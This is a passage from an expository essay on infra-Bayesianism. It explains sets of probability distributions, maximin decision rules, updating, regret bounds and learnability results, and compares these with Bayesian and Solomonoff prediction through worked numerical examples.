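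A defender can instead treat the probabilities as useful weights for forecasting, without making any claim about truth, as in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison with experts. This avoids the puzzle, but the weights then need some other justification, such as the loss bound. For anything beyond log loss, that justification must include facts about the world. The service station's agent needs a summary that leaves out little of importance and a world where it can recover from mistakes. The retailer needs demand to stay stable for orders it never tries.

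*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues similarly about forecasts that computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior lose its guarantee of convergence, and that Bayesians with different priors can expect to agree in the end only if they share "substantive assumptions about the world" beyond its being computable. Such assumptions are often true, which is why approximate models work as well as they do in weather forecasting and engineering. But they replace the assumption of realizability in the original theorems, so anyone who relies on an approximate model has to state and justify them.

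## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent that lacks the computing power for an exact model of its world may still know something exact about that world. Someone who can't predict the weather can know that a hot stove burns. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents with this kind of knowledge. It assumes that the world has some simple, easy-to-compute properties that the agent can exploit, but drops the assumption that the whole world is simple and easy to compute.

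### Sets of probability distributions

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the real distribution belongs to the set. For a single coin flip, the set might contain every distribution with a probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

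The sets are convex, meaning any weighted average of two members is also a member. Including these averages doesn't change the worst case, because the expected reward under an average of two distributions lies between the expected rewards under each.

Kosoy's main example on AXRP is an endless sequence of bits. Suppose the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no constraint on the odd-numbered ones. The set for this hypothesis contains every distribution under which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin flips, and in others they follow a pattern that no program can compute. The hypothesis takes one line to state no matter how complicated the odd bits are.

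Filan asked why an ordinary Bayesian could not just average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average would give definite forecasts about every bit. For example, if the odd bits are fair coin flips under the average, it assigns probability 1 to about half of them being 1 in the long run. If they all turn out to be 1, that forecast is badly wrong, even though the hypothesis about the even bits is still true.

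### The maximin rule

The agent judges a policy π under a hypothesis H by its worst case:

value of π under H = minimum, over all distributions μ in H, of the expected utility of π under μ.

It then chooses the policy with the highest value, so the rule is called maximin. Writers often describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary, Murphy, who can pick any distribution in the set.

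Suppose the agent can bet $1 at even odds on each bit of Kosoy's sequence, or decline. Betting on 0 at every even position wins $1 each time. A bet at an odd position loses $1 in the worst case, so the agent declines it. Over 100 bits, the agent is sure to win $50.

An agent normally has many hypotheses, with a prior probability w(H) for each. Kosoy's rule takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across them:

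value of π = sum over H of w(H) × (value of π under H).

A possible disaster influences the agent's decision only if some actions would make its worst case better. This answers the common worry that the agent would think of nothing but disasters. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to a hypothesis under which one action is worth 10 and another is worth 6, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything can happen, including a fatal meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death, worth 0, whatever the agent does. The two actions therefore score 9.5 and 5.7, in the same order as before.

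### Updating without abandoning the plan

Learning from observations takes more care. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and their averages. A warning light has a 50% chance of coming on under A and a 1% chance under B. If the light stays off, the agent gets 10. If it comes on, a bold action earns 10 under A and 0 under B, while a cautious action earns 4 under both.

Before seeing the light, the agent should plan to be bold. The bold plan is worth 10 under A and 9.9 under B, so its worst case is 9.9, while the cautious plan is worth only 7 under A, so its worst case is at most 7. If the light comes on and the agent updates A and B separately by Bayes' rule, then takes the worst case again, boldness is worth 0 and caution is worth 4. The agent would abandon its plan, even though the light was strong evidence against B.

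Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is the probability the distribution assigned to what the agent has seen. The other is how much the possibilities that did not occur contributed to the expected reward under that distribution. For B these are 0.01 and 9.9, so boldness is worth 0.01 × 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. For A they are 0.5 and 5, so caution is worth 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7. The worst cases are the same as before, and the agent keeps to its plan.

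### What the theory guarantees

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M gives a set of possible distributions for each action. It is true if the real distribution is in the right set in every round. Within those limits the world can change its behaviour at any time, even in response to what the agent did earlier. The agent's regret against M is

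maximum, over all worlds consistent with M, of [T × (M's maximin reward per round) − the agent's expected total reward].

If the agent's regret against a hypothesis M grows more slowly than T, its average reward eventually exceeds M's worst-case value or gets as close to it as one likes. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If an action always yields an average reward of at least 0.7, the hypothesis that it yields at least 0.4 is also true, and an agent with low regret against both will get about 0.7 or more.

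A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting achieves low regret against every member. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi proves learnability for hypotheses in which the set depends only on the latest action. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can make a poor action look good for a while, but only by letting the agent do well with it. Once that action's average loss rises above what the best action guarantees, the agent switches.

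Kosoy proved a more general result for worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. This condition rules out permanent mistakes, which the theory handles no better than ordinary learning theory.

### A bet against a better predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares a Bayesian called Bob with an infra-Bayesian called Ingrid. Each plays against Omega, which can predict the answers to questions and what its opponents will say. The game has two yes-no questions, and all four combinations of correct answers are equally likely. Omega asks one of them. The player can decline to answer, or can answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong.

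Bob expects to be right half the time, so he values each bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so his actual expected result per round is

1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Over 100 rounds he expects to win $5 and will lose $47.50 on average.

Bob cannot solve this by adopting a different distribution over Omega's questions. Under any distribution, either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least 50% once he hears the question, so one of the bets always looks worth at least five cents. He would have to believe that his answer affects which answer is correct in order to decline, which the essay describes as an odd view of cause and effect.

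Ingrid's hypothesis contains every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the correct answers. Whatever answers she plans to give, in one of these cases Omega picks a question she will get wrong whenever there is one. Betting is worth −$0.475 in the worst case and declining is worth $0, so she declines. She does not need to model how Omega makes its predictions, which could take far more computation than she has.

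The example assumes that Omega can predict Ingrid's actual answers. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whichever question it asked, and betting would be worth five cents. Declining also costs her five cents a round if Omega picks questions at random. Her prior could include random selection as a separate, narrower hypothesis. To have low regret against it, she would have to try some bets and continue if they paid off.

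### Regular bits among arbitrary ones

Bob loses money because he has to act on his forecasts. An agent that only makes forecasts may not need sets of distributions. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves the result mentioned earlier, that a rescaled version of Solomonoff's method can learn regular bits among arbitrary ones.

The theorem covers every computable rule for the regular bits. Suppose a program that always halts reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions and is never wrong, the rescaled probability of the correct bit tends to one at the positions where it predicts. The proof uses this rule to find exactly where any other program's output first breaks it. Cutting the other program off at that point turns it into a complete description of a finite string, and such descriptions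 make up a vanishing share of the total weight of the programs that match the sequence.

The original version, whose forecasts do not sum to one, can fail even if the rule is just that each even bit repeats the bit before it. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that follows this rule, yet the original version's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to one. The missing probability belongs to programs that print nothing more, not to the wrong bit, so an agent that only has to name the likelier bit will do equally well with either version.

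An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to predict the regular part of a partly regular world if it only predicts, the rule is deterministic, and computing power is unlimited. Lattimore and colleagues left random rules as an open problem and gave no bound on how long learning takes.

An agent with a small hypothesis class has less protection. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 1 with probability 90%. Under the second, even bits are fair coin flips and odd bits are 0 with probability 90%. If every bit is 0, each pair of bits multiplies the weight of the second hypothesis by 4.5 relative to the first. After ten pairs, the second hypothesis has over three million times the weight of the first, and the agent has given up a correct rule about the even bits because of a mistake about the odd ones.

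A designer could prevent this by giving every hypothesis the same fair-coin forecast for the odd bits, so that those forecasts cancel out in the comparison. But that requires knowing in advance which bits are irregular, or including many combinations. A hypothesis that makes no predictions about the odd bits cannot lose support because of them.

### Why assume the worst?

A commenter who summarised the theory soon after its publication asked why an agent should plan for the worst case rather than, say, the best. The commenter accepted that people are cautious but thought human caution was quite different from literal worst-case planning.

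A defender replied that if a hypothesis in a learnable class is true, an agent that plans for the worst case eventually gets at least the value guaranteed under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case gives no similar guarantee. Another defence was that the agent assumes the worst only about things that are both unknown and unknowable, since it can learn narrower hypotheses where they hold. Kosoy also pointed out on AXRP that economists use the same mathematics to describe aversion to risk.

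These replies explain what the agent gains, but not whether the gain outweighs the drawbacks. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option was better, but represented whether the world was safe or risky only as a set of possibilities.

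When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky had a median regret of about 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

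Worst-case planning therefore protected well against a bad prior but sacrificed performance when the danger was rare. The experiment provides less evidence about realizability, because the Bayesian agent's hypothesis class included the risky worlds but its prior gave them too little weight. Aryal and colleagues also restrict their agent to small problems in which the situation never changes, and the worst-case regret they report still grows linearly with time.

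### "Pretty weak" guarantees

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. One reason is that the flawed policy described earlier, which takes a bad action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, can still have low regret.

Suppose the agent loses three units whenever it sees a 1, and one more whenever it takes the bad action. If Murphy can choose any bits, he can show 1 every time, and the agent loses three units per step. If he follows the alternating pattern, the agent loses an average of 1.5 units per step from the bits and one from the bad action, or 2.5. This is less than three, so the flaw does not increase the agent's worst-case loss. But in a world that does alternate, the agent will take the bad action forever.

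Partial hypotheses can remove some flaws of this kind. Consider the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, and a policy that takes the bad action for as long as it sees that sequence. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses describes the sequence only partly, with the short rule that every bit at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is 0 and the rest could be anything. Against a policy without the flaw, the worst Murphy can do under this hypothesis is show 1 at all the other positions, which make up two thirds of the total, for a loss of two units per step. The square-free sequence has 1s at about 61% of positions, which gives a loss of 1.82 units per step, and the bad action raises this to 2.82. That is well above two units, so an agent with low regret cannot have this flaw.

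The guarantee can lapse when things go better for the agent than any of its hypotheses allows. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns. The rain then stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If none of its hypotheses allows for this much good luck, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

A commenter defending the theory replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it, and that some exploration is unavoidable. The commenter conceded that low regret alone does not rule out this behaviour and proposed a stricter standard, requiring the agent to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. The commenter then withdrew that standard because two hypotheses can both be true but share no optimal policy.

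Matolcsi also doubts that hypotheses detailed enough to prevent such failures would fit inside a realistic agent. The same commenter expects that a rich but manageable prior exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many fields. That success is good evidence that the world has regularities bounded systems can find, but it does not show that those systems have true partial hypotheses, which the guarantees require.

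### How fast such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy have since made the guarantees more precise. Their method forecasts with a prediction market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits whenever the forecasts fall outside that hypothesis's set. Since the bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, the forecasts can't stay far outside the set for long. For a million hypotheses, the total error stays below about 19 with 99% probability, on a scale where the error in one round is at most 1.

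A forecast can also be too optimistic while staying within the set a hypothesis allows. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an option pays at least 0.7 on average. If the option actually averages 0.8 and the forecast is always 0.9, the forecast is still consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has nothing to correct. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the agent earns less than the market's forecast.

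The method applies to worlds with a limited number of states, where each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for the next state and reward. The new bound on regret over T episodes grows roughly as the square root of T, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and about 1,000 times as many under the old one.

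The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same rate. This gap is significant because the theory's main argument against Bayesianism is that agents have limited computing power.

### The realizability condition that remains

The guarantees still require at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability. Sets make this much easier to achieve. In the earlier three-state chain, no fixed probability of moving from B to a was exactly right, but it is true that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.21, whatever has happened so far. A good approximation with a known margin of error can thus become a true partial hypothesis.

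The margin has to be wide enough to allow for occasional faults. A single faulty bit refutes "every even bit is 0", while "each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 99%" can still be true. But a wider set of probabilities is less useful to the agent. If an event has a probability between 0.55 and 0.65, a $1 bet on it at even odds has an expected gain of at least $0.10. If the agent can say only that the probability is between 0.45 and 0.75, it should decline the bet, because in the worst case the expected loss is $0.10. The hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every world and takes no effort to compute, but gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

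The agent also needs enough computing resources to find the hypothesis and use it. Suppose the even bits come from a pseudorandom generator with a hidden 128-bit seed, and the odd bits are arbitrary. A short, fast rule predicts the even bits exactly, but the agent has no more chance of finding the seed than it had in the earlier toy world. Infra-Bayesianism can help the agent only if the world also has some regularity that is easier to find and useful for choosing what to do.
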